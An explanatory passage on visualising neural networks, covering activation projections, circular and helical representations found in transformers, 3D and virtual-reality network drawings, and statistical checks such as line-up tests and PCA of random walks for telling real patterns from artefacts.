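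A fixed linear projection also makes training easier to follow, because a point moves only when its activations change. The digit network learned to recognise 1s at epoch 14 and 7s at epoch 21, and both events were easy to see in a linear projection. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, all the points moved, so the events were hard to notice. Li and colleagues still recommend nonlinear methods for finding clusters, because these methods make better use of two dimensions. They also acknowledge that the Grand Tour is harder to apply to wide layers.

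### What projections of image classifiers revealed

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) presents t-SNE plots of hidden layers for images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each plot shows 2,000 images as points coloured by class. t-SNE did not use the classes, so any separation of the colours must come from the activations.

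They measured this separation with the "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the same class as the point. With ten classes, a random arrangement would score roughly 10%. The table gives their results for test images. "Fully connected" refers to a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each.

| Images | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit |
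|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, fully connected, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, fully connected, trained | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, fully connected, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, fully connected, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, fully connected, trained | 67% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, convolutional, trained | 85.02% |
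| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer, convolutional, trained | 53.43% |

The plot of the untrained MNIST network has clear clusters even though the network has learned nothing, because the digits are already well separated as raw pixels and random weights preserve much of this separation. Clusters in a trained network are therefore evidence of learning only if they are clearer than those in the pixels or in an untrained copy.

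The CIFAR-10 plot, by contrast, makes the network look less accurate than it was. The classes overlap heavily, but the network classified 78.7% of the images correctly. Rauber and colleagues conclude that clear separation implies an easy task, but that a task with poor separation is not necessarily difficult.

In the house-number data, each digit formed two clusters instead of one. They looked at the images behind the points and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. They suspected that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the images to outlines, which look similar in both cases, and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 points for the convolutional one. The conversion also removed colour and other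 details, so the gain may not come entirely from the difference between light and dark digits.

Rauber and colleagues also plotted neurons instead of images. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations across the images. For this plot they used multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances, not only the short ones. In an MNIST network, the neurons that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered before training but lay close together afterward.

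### Circles for modular addition

Researchers have also found shapes in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, numbers or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of activations, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another.

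Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Heat maps of a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs showed regular waves, so they plotted how strongly each wave frequency appeared in the network's weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, six stood out in the embedding, the weights that turn each number into a list of activations. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

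Each frequency k corresponds to a circle on which the number a has the angle 360° × ka/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. The network scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, every term is 1. A single circle would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies right next to the correct one on the circle for frequency 14 and scores 0.998, but it lies almost opposite on the circle for frequency 35 and scores −0.99.

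The five circles span ten directions in the activations of the hidden neurons. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions, the network did worse than if it had given all answers equal probability. When they kept only these directions, its error fell by half. This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers with the circles and needs little else. Such a test is necessary because a network may hardly use a prominent pattern, as was the case with the sixth frequency in the embedding.

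Other networks solve the same problem differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple one-layer networks without attention use all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Those studies also found that changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how the waves emerge from random weights in two-layer networks and attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the wave with the most favorable random start comes to dominate.

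### Circles for weekdays and months

Days of the week also repeat in a cycle, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for them in ordinary language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders, then applied PCA to the part of the activations that each group described. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did days and months in Mistral 7B.

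The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, as in the clock example with mornings and afternoons. The first component measured intensity, which changed the radius of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone.

To find out whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got only 8 right, about the same as guessing, even though it has a circle for weekdays.

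The researchers then changed the activations at the weekday token in Mistral and Llama. They moved the activations' position on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to add two days, it should now favour Saturday. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations with those from a real Thursday prompt. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

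It is less clear whether the positions between the days mean anything. In a PCA plot from Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in three models and report mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The time of day moved a point around the circle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted points by similar amounts.

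The model stored most of its information about the time of day outside the plane of the weekday circle, which a plot of the circle alone could not have revealed. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day on the circle. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the plane shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

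Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Earlier work had reported smooth changes, but they found these only when they intervened close to the output. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names. They caution that weekdays are discrete, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

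When Gupta and colleagues plotted activations for weekdays in text from web pages, the points for each day were so scattered that they nearly filled the gaps between days, which seemed to contradict the idea of seven states. They then made seven versions of each passage, one for each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven from each version. The points fell into seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter had come from passages shifting the whole circle, not from positions between days.

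Even the circle's role in calendar arithmetic is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Sheridan Feucht and others argue that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about such cycles. If so, Llama could represent the day on a circle without using the circle to add to it.

### Helices for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 rose almost linearly with the number. A frequency plot showed peaks for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Combining the line with a circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives a helix, where height represents a number's size and angle represents its last digit. On this helix, 7, 17 and 27 have the same angle but different heights.

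Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activations for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Their plots show a line and one circle for each T. For T = 2 the circle is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because the sine is zero for every whole number.

They chose these plotting directions by fitting the formula, so the plots are weaker evidence than circles found by PCA, which does not search for circles. As a check, they fitted the same formula to the numbers in a random order, and the fitted activations had no relevant effect on the model's answers.

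The main test was activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run and measures the effect on the output. The researchers gave the model a problem with a wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation of those for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points. The real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, an approximation from nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09.

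The proposed method of addition resembles turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for T = 10, 3 is at 108° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. However, the helix doesn't fully describe how the model stores numbers. It did worse than the principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

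### A curve for counting characters

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although it receives tokens and cannot see the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, keeps track of the number of characters in a line.

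Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The points formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components and continued to twist in the next three. These six components covered 95% of the variance. A simple linear test would have suggested a straight line instead, because a linear formula predicts the count from the activations very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between a separate direction for every count, which would take up too much space, and a single line, which would not keep the counts distinct enough.

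PCA can produce smooth curves even from random walks, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the curve. Removing its leading principal components from an early layer greatly increased the model's error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. They then took a prompt with 42 characters in its last line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six plotted dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

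The plot shows averages, so it looks cleaner than the activations for individual tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count from single tokens, and the typical error was about 5 characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) projected individual tokens onto a fixed helix for counts from 20 to 300, and the helix accounted for only 18% of their variance. Removing the helix had little effect at shorter line widths but increased the error as the lines grew wider.

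The same paper used the shape as a training target. A model trained to arrange its counts along an ideal helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for one trained to arrange them along a straight line. A model trained directly on the line-breaking task did better than either, with an average error of 4.6 characters.

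## Does a third dimension help?

The number helices and the curve for counting characters both bend in more than two directions, so a flat plot can show only part of them at a time. One remedy is to add a third axis to the plot. People can also use three dimensions to draw the network itself, with its neurons and connections spread through a volume. Someone usually has to choose where to put the neurons in such a drawing, whereas the data determine where each point goes in a plot.

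### A helix in GPT-2

The simplest helix has the coordinates x = cos t, y = sin t and z = t. One full turn looks like this:

| | t = 0 | t = π/2 | t = π | t = 3π/2 | t = 2π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1.57 | 3.14 | 4.71 | 6.28 |

From above, a viewer sees only x and y. Since x² + y² = 1, the helix looks like a circle, and its first and last points fall on the same spot although they are 6.28 apart. From the side, with z running across the page and x up it, the helix looks like a wave. The points no longer overlap, but some distances are wrong. The ends of any quarter turn are 2.11 apart in three dimensions. In the side view, the ends of the quarter turn from t = π/4 to t = 3π/4 are still 2.11 apart, but those of the quarter turn from t = −π/4 to t = π/4 are only 1.57 apart because they have the same x.

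A flat circle or a flat wave would produce the same pictures, so a viewer cannot identify a helix from either view alone. The two views together contain all three coordinates, so a viewer who can match points between them, for example by colour, can work out the shape. But the shape is much easier to see in a three-dimensional plot that the viewer can rotate.

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found a helix in the weights of GPT-2, a language model that can read up to 1,024 tokens at once. To mark the order of the tokens, the smallest version of GPT-2 adds a list of 768 numbers to each token's activations, based only on the token's position. Training sets these numbers, and the positional embedding matrix stores them, with one row for each position. When Yedidia applied PCA to the rows, three components covered 90% of the variance, and a plot of these components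 showed a helix running from the first positions to the last. An engineer might instead have used a single entry to count the positions, which would put all the rows on a straight line.

Other people had already noticed traces of the helix in flat views. A Reddit post reported that many individual columns of the matrix look roughly like sine waves, and Lukas Finnevden had found that the similarity between rows rises and falls periodically. Yedidia points out that the helix explains both observations. A column is close to a mixture of x, y and z, so it looks like the wave in the side view. Rows a full turn apart have the same x and y, so they are similar again.

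Among nine versions of GPT-2 (four from OpenAI and five from Stanford), the helix was clear in all but the largest, gpt2-xl. In the OpenAI models, the end of the helix with the earliest positions looked frayed. Leaving out the first 100 positions removed the fraying and raised the share of variance that the three components covered, so the earliest positions may rely partly on other directions.

Yedidia doesn't test how later layers use the helix and leaves open why training produces it. Readers of the post suggested that the shape makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because a step of that length is the same rotation and shift everywhere along the helix. A straight line also has this property, but a curve can keep the positions distinct in less space, as with the character counts. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2*, Gibson (2025) reports that the size of the rows varies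 only moderately after the first 100 positions. This may help because GPT-2 repeatedly rescales its activations, which could distort the information about position if the sizes varied more. Gibson also notes that modern models no longer add positional embeddings in this way, so the plot describes an older design.

### Drawing the network in space

Three dimensions suit drawings of image networks. The neurons in a convolutional layer already have positions on a flat sheet, like pixels, so the third dimension can show the order of the layers. *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) describes a browser program that draws a network this way. The user draws a digit and watches the neurons change colour as the network classifies it.

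Harley's program shows only the connections leading into the neuron under the cursor, because lines for all the connections would have filled the space between the layers. Clicking on a neuron shows its inputs, its output and the calculation between them. Broad, in *Visualising Topological Structures of Activation in Artificial Neural Networks*, considers this an effective way to avoid the clutter that hides important connections.

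For language models, the best-known example is LLM Visualization, which *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects* describes as a 3D model of a working GPT-style network. It shows the network as blocks of small cells, each representing one number. Blue cells are weights, and green cells are values that the network computes from its input. In the accompanying lesson, a network with only about 85,000 parameters (weights and biases) sorts six letters alphabetically, as Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) explains. The lesson teaches the order of the calculations, and the blocks show the size of each weight matrix. A viewer would still have to interpret the numbers in the cells to learn why the network gives a particular answer.

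Other researchers have put networks into virtual reality. In *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality* (2019), Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues built a bright virtual room with a model of a convolutional network on the floor. Each layer is a box whose dimensions match the size of its output, and selecting a box shows the layer's input, filters and output on the wall. In *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts*, Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen instead draw whole convolutional networks as points and lines. They hypothesize that experts could find such drawings useful.

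Tests of these programs provide little evidence on whether the third dimension helps. Harley measured how quickly the program responds and writes that a thorough test of its teaching value would ideally be a randomised trial with students. Meissler and colleagues tested their virtual room with 14 people, most of whom knew little about convolutional networks. The participants said that their knowledge had improved and that they could concentrate well, but they did not have to solve any problems to show what they had learned. The researchers acknowledge that, without a comparison group, the improvement may only reflect the time participants spent on the subject. Seven of the 14 could imagine the visualisation as an ordinary desktop program.

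*An Interactive 3D Visualization Tool* (Fatemi Pour, 2022) describes a program that displays VGG16, an image network whose last convolutional layers each produce 512 maps of activations. The program groups similar maps and shows one summary image for each group. Eight people answered a questionnaire comparing it with a version that lacked the grouping and with CNN Explainer, a two-dimensional teaching tool. Fatemi Pour concludes that grouping the maps helps users understand the network. This finding is about how much to show, and the same grouping would be possible in two dimensions.

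*Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (2019) is more critical. It discusses Harley's program and a similar one called TensorSpace.js, and argues that existing 3D programs overload beginners with information but lack the functions that experts need. It presents virtual reality as a solution because users can move around freely. *Towards the Holodeck* (2016) offers some informal support for this. About 50 visitors tried a virtual-reality view of a network whose neurons have positions in space, and they quickly began to walk around and point out individual neurons. The researchers had not yet done a systematic study.

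### Tracing paths with stereo and motion

Controlled experiments on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links, provide better evidence. In *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions*, Ware and Franck (1996) expected only a small benefit from a third dimension, because people see only the surfaces of objects and their two eyes receive almost the same image.

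Their participants looked at random graphs with two nodes marked in red and had to decide whether a path of two links joined them. The correct answer was yes half of the time. In the flat condition, the computer removed the depth from a three-dimensional layout. In the stereo condition, special glasses gave each eye its own image. In the motion condition, the view changed as participants moved their heads, as if the graph were a solid object near the screen. The number of errors was roughly proportional to the number of nodes. The table gives the error rates for 100 nodes according to Ware and Franck's fitted lines:

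| View | Errors at 100 nodes | Largest graph tested | Graph size at the same error rate, compared with flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 37% | 105 nodes | 1 |
| Stereo | 23% | 171 nodes | 1.6 times |
| Motion | 17% | 225 nodes | 2.2 times |
| Stereo and motion | 12% | 291 nodes | 3 times |

Another experiment used graphs of 75 nodes and 100 links. The error rate was 26% for the flat view, 15.4% with stereo alone, 11.4% on average with motion alone and 7.5% on average with both. The source of the motion (head movement, hand movement with a mouse or automatic rotation) made no clear difference. But a still picture in perspective was not significantly better than a flat one. A printed 3D figure of a network lacks the stereo and motion cues that helped these participants most.

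Ware and Mitchell (2008), in *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, used a stereoscopic display with much higher resolution. With both stereo and motion, untrained viewers made errors in fewer than 10% of trials on graphs of 333 nodes, and skilled viewers did equally well on graphs of up to 1,000 nodes. Ware and Mitchell describe this as a tenfold increase in readable graph size over a flat display.

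These experiments don't show whether people need to perceive depth. Ware and Franck suggest that motion may help because it reveals which lines merely cross and which node each line reaches. If so, moving the nodes of a flat drawing at random might work just as well. The flat drawings were also simple, with straight lines that often overlapped.

McGuffin, Servera and Forest (2022), in *Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks*, made the flat view easier to read by bending its links around the nodes. In virtual reality, 34 people held graphs of 70 nodes and 140 links with a controller and judged how many links, from one to five, the shortest path between two nodes had. They still made fewer errors in 3D. They did almost all the turning with the hand rather than the head, so McGuffin and colleagues suggest that rotating a 3D drawing on an ordinary screen would already help. But the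 comparison was not completely even, because the flat view used a flattened version of the 3D layout. Its paths were more winding, and a layout designed for two dimensions might have done better.

### What depth costs

McGuffin and colleagues also list the known drawbacks of 3D views: objects hide one another, depth can be ambiguous, perspective distorts sizes, text is hard to read and navigation is complicated. Perspective is a particular problem when drawings show weights by size. A square at twice the distance looks half as wide and takes up a quarter of the area, so in a Hinton diagram drawn in depth, a weight of 4 would look the same as a weight of 1 at half the distance. Showing weights by colour avoids this, but colour is harder to read accurately.

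In layered drawings like Harley's, one sheet of neurons can hide another until the viewer moves the camera. In the study by McGuffin and colleagues, users could highlight a node's links with a mouse. Highlighting seemed to help in the flat view but not in 3D, where 14 of the 34 users complained about it. One complaint was that the cursor was difficult to position in depth. Some of Ware and Franck's participants found it stressful to view the graphs with stereo and head tracking.

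### From sparse graphs to dense layers

The graphs in these experiments had far fewer links than most neural networks. Ware and Mitchell varied the numbers of nodes and links separately and found that the number of links minus the number of nodes best accounted for the error rate. The next table calculates this difference for two of the test graphs, a small fully connected layer and a digit network with 784, 300, 100 and 10 neurons that Harley also trained:

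| Graph | Nodes | Links | Links minus nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuffin and colleagues | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| Ware and Franck, largest graph | 291 | 388 | 97 |
| 35 neurons connected to 35 others | 70 | 1,225 | 1,155 |
| Harley's fully connected network | 1,194 | 266,200 | 265,006 |

By this measure, even the layer with 70 neurons is much harder than the largest graph in Ware and Franck's experiments. We can't predict an error rate for something so dense from their results, but the results give no reason to expect that people could trace its connections in 3D.

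The links in these experiments had no weights, as in the comparisons of lines and grids, so participants only had to find a path. That would be trivial in Harley's fully connected network, where each input has 30,000 paths to each output, one for every pairing of a neuron in the first hidden layer with a neuron in the second.

The experiments become more relevant when a drawing leaves out most of the links. To give Harley's network as few links per neuron as Ware and Franck's graphs, a program could keep only about 1,600 links, or 0.6%. People might then follow paths through a rotating drawing, but they would not know what the missing 99.4% contribute. If training has already set most of the weights to zero, the drawing can leave out those links without losing information.

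## How can a viewer tell a real pattern from an accident?

A pattern in a drawing of a network can mislead in three ways, and each calls for a different check. The pattern may be noise, like a face in the clouds. The plotting method may have created it, as when t-SNE draws a tight cluster and a loose one at the same size. Or it may be real but not affect the network's outputs, like large weights on pixels that are always blank.

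### The line-up test

People easily see patterns in noise, a tendency called apophenia. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates this with nine histograms of computer-generated random scores, presented as the accuracy of 500 people on nine tasks. Every score was equally likely, yet one histogram seems to peak around 70%, and another seems to have few scores between 20% and 30%. Most people expect such histograms to be much flatter than they are.

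Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, propose a test that works like a police line-up:

1. Decide what the data would be like if there were nothing to find, and generate 19 data sets of this kind. This description is the null model.
2. Plot the 19 data sets in exactly the same way as the real one.
3. Put the real plot in a random position among the 19 null plots.
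4. Ask someone who has never seen the real plot which of the 20 looks most different.

If the null model is true of the real data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A researcher who has already studied the real plot would recognise it, so someone else has to be the viewer.

Several viewers can give stronger evidence. If k out of K viewers choose the real plot, the p-value is the probability that at least k would do so by guessing. For two out of five, this is:

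P(X ≥ 2) = 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

(Buja and colleagues print P(X ≤ k), which must be a slip, because the value they give for the case in which all K viewers succeed, 0.05 to the power K, fits only P(X ≥ k).) The calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently. But they all look at the same 20 plots, so if the real one looks odd by chance, several viewers may choose it.

A viewer's failure to find the real plot doesn't show that the data have no structure. One line-up by Buja and colleagues uses daily returns of HSBC shares. They expect readers to struggle to tell the real series for 2005 from shuffled versions, because the market was calm that year. The series for 1998 to 2005 is easier to pick out because it contains two bursts of volatility. A plot of activations can likewise fail to show a pattern that only some inputs produce.

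### A line-up for a weight matrix

The small weight matrix from the discussion of sorting has four hidden neurons and four inputs. Each neuron has two weights of 1 and two of 0, and sorting the rows and columns produced two clean blocks. One can make a null plot by shuffling the weights within each row and then sorting the rows and columns again. Without this second sort, a viewer could pick out the real matrix just because it was the only one sorted.

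Each row can hold its two 1s in six ways, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible matrices. Of these, 18 (1 in 72) can be sorted into the same two blocks. The chance that at least one of the 19 null plots also has two clean blocks is 1 − (71/72)¹⁹, or about 23%, so the real matrix would usually be the only one with blocks. In a larger matrix, clean blocks would be much less likely to appear by chance.

The figure of 1 in 72 is a poor substitute for a line-up because someone would calculate it only after noticing the blocks. If the matrix had shown a diagonal stripe instead, the same person would have calculated the odds of a stripe. Buja and colleagues warn against confirming a visual discovery with a test designed for it afterwards. A line-up avoids this problem because the viewer can react to any feature, in the null plots as well as in the real one.

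Their examples don't include neural networks, but the same reasoning applies. The null plots should lack the structure that the researcher claims to have found and keep everything else as similar as possible. The right null model therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable null plots |
|---|---|
| A neuron's weights are arranged in a pattern | Each neuron's weights shuffled among its inputs |
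| The hidden neurons form groups | The same shuffle, with the rows and columns sorted again |
| The pattern comes from training | Untrained networks of the same design, with new random weights |
| The pattern reflects the right answers as well as the inputs | Networks trained on the same inputs with the answers shuffled |

A poor choice of comparison pictures can make the test too easy. In a network that reads digits, training changes the weights of neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so a picture of a trained neuron's weights tends to be smoother than a picture of the same weights shuffled. A viewer who picks out the real picture has shown that the weights are not randomly arranged, but not that the neuron detects part of a digit. Networks trained on shuffled answers are a fairer comparison because the similarity of neighbouring pixels affects their weights too.

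An untrained network's weights may be much smaller than a trained network's, so if all the plots shared a scale, the trained network's plot would stand out for that reason alone. Giving each plot its own scale makes the viewer judge the pattern rather than the overall size of the weights.

### Two comparisons for the neurons of BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how conclusions about the language model BERT can change with the comparison. The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels. For each neuron they chose in BERT's final layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most strongly.

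For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked at only one source would have a clear but incomplete idea of what the neuron responds to.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew each set's source, but not whether it contained top sentences or a random selection. Some sets contained the top sentences for a random direction, a random mixture of neurons.

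| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The comparison with random sentences shows that the patterns are not just noise. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so the patterns are no evidence that BERT reserves individual neurons for particular concepts.

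Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and the four sources occupy separate regions. The sentences from one source that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close neighbours and to share something, while the furthest sentences from another source are in a different region and share something else. On average, the researchers counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

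Some patterns did extend beyond a single source. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27.0% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend. For the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets together, the figure was 7.4%. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several data sets.

### Shapes made by the plotting method

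Some programs search for a projection that shows the pattern the viewer hopes to see. Buja and colleagues searched for the two-dimensional projection that best separated three types of leukaemia, using 3,571 measurements of gene activity from each of 72 patients. They then shuffled the type labels among the patients 19 times and repeated the search each time. Most of the shuffled plots also showed separate groups.

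With so many variables and so few patients, the program can nearly always find a direction that separates the groups, so separation alone is not evidence of a real difference between the types. But the separation was clearest in the real plot, which is evidence of one. The same problem arises when someone uses a few hundred labelled inputs to find a projection of several thousand neurons that separates the labels.

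PCA doesn't use labels, but it can turn random movement into a smooth curve. Researchers sometimes record all of a network's weights at many moments during training and use PCA to draw the path that the weights followed. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot would look like if the weights moved at random. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

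xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

If a random walk has many more dimensions than steps, any two of its steps are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. With steps of length 1, positions 9 steps apart are about 3 apart, and positions 100 steps apart are about 10 apart. This is true of every such walk, and the shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the points, so the plots of all these walks look almost the same.

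After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

(1/k) × cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The curve is smooth because each component combines a great many dimensions, so the jolts of individual steps largely average out. Slow movements dominate because each step carries over into every later position.

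The first two components form a parabola. If θ stands for πt/n, the first coordinate is cos θ and the second is ½ cos 2θ, which equals cos² θ − ½:

| Part of the walk completed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who saw this plot might think that training had changed direction halfway through. But nothing special happens halfway through a random walk.

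Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the formula. They also trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. Plots from the middle of its training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance. That larger share suggests that the weights drifted steadily in one direction. The smooth curve isn't evidence about the training, because a random walk produces it too.

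The formula also helps judge the curved shapes found in language models. In GPT-2's positional embeddings, three components covered 90% of the variance, but three components of a long random walk would cover 83%. For the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components covered 95%, compared with 91% for a random walk. So when points have an order and neighbouring points are similar, a high share of the variance in a few components is only weak evidence of a special structure.

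The shape of the GPT-2 helix is better evidence of a real pattern, because two of its coordinates oscillate at the same frequency, whereas every component of a random walk has a different frequency. For the character counts, the best evidence comes from experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations.

### Drawings checked against a known answer

Researchers can also test a way of reading weights on a problem with a known answer. In *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) generated artificial data from a structure they had designed, trained networks on the data, and checked whether the structure appeared in drawings of the weights.

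The structure had 16 inputs, two layers of hidden causes and 16 outputs. Each input acted directly on one hidden cause. Young and colleagues chose the connections so that the outputs each hidden cause affected formed a recognisable picture on a 4 by 4 grid, such as a plus sign or a small square. There were seven different pictures, two of which combined others.

They made six data sets of 5,000 examples each, with different rules and amounts of noise. In two, they embedded the artificial data in real data about mutations and gene activity in tumours, for a total of 650 inputs and 84 outputs. They compared several methods, including ordinary networks and "redundant input" networks, which feed a copy of the inputs into every hidden layer. They trained both kinds of network with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushed most weights close to zero.

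For each hidden neuron, Young and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices between the neuron and the outputs, as in the Circuits researchers' expanded weights. They drew the product as a heat map, then used a threshold to turn it into a pattern of ones and zeros. A pattern counted as correct if it differed from a planted picture in at most one cell. Random patterns would rarely pass, since at most 7 × 17 = 119 of the 65,536 possible patterns are that close to a planted picture.

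The researchers calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the patterns in a network that match a planted picture, and recall is the share of the planted pictures that appear in the network. One ordinary network showed six of the seven pictures and no false ones, so its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.86. Another showed four, along with three false ones, and scored 0.57 on both. The table gives the averages for the ten networks of each kind that best balanced small weights with accurate predictions:

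| Data | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Redundant input: precision | Redundant input: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Linear rules, high noise | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| "Or" rules, high noise | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Mixed logical rules, moderate noise | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| "Or" rules within tumour data | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
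| Mixed logical rules within tumour data | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With the noisy linear data, about two thirds of the patterns in the ordinary networks were false, but these networks predicted the outputs almost as well as the redundant input networks (an average error of 9.31 compared with 9.19). So a network can predict well even if its weights don't show the process behind the data.

The drawings may have represented the networks accurately despite the false patterns. A network can reach the right outputs by different steps from those that generated the data, and an accurate drawing would show the network's steps. The experiment tested whether a reader could learn about the data from the weights. Testing whether a drawing describes the network correctly requires intervening in the network or, as with the curve detectors, rebuilding it by hand.

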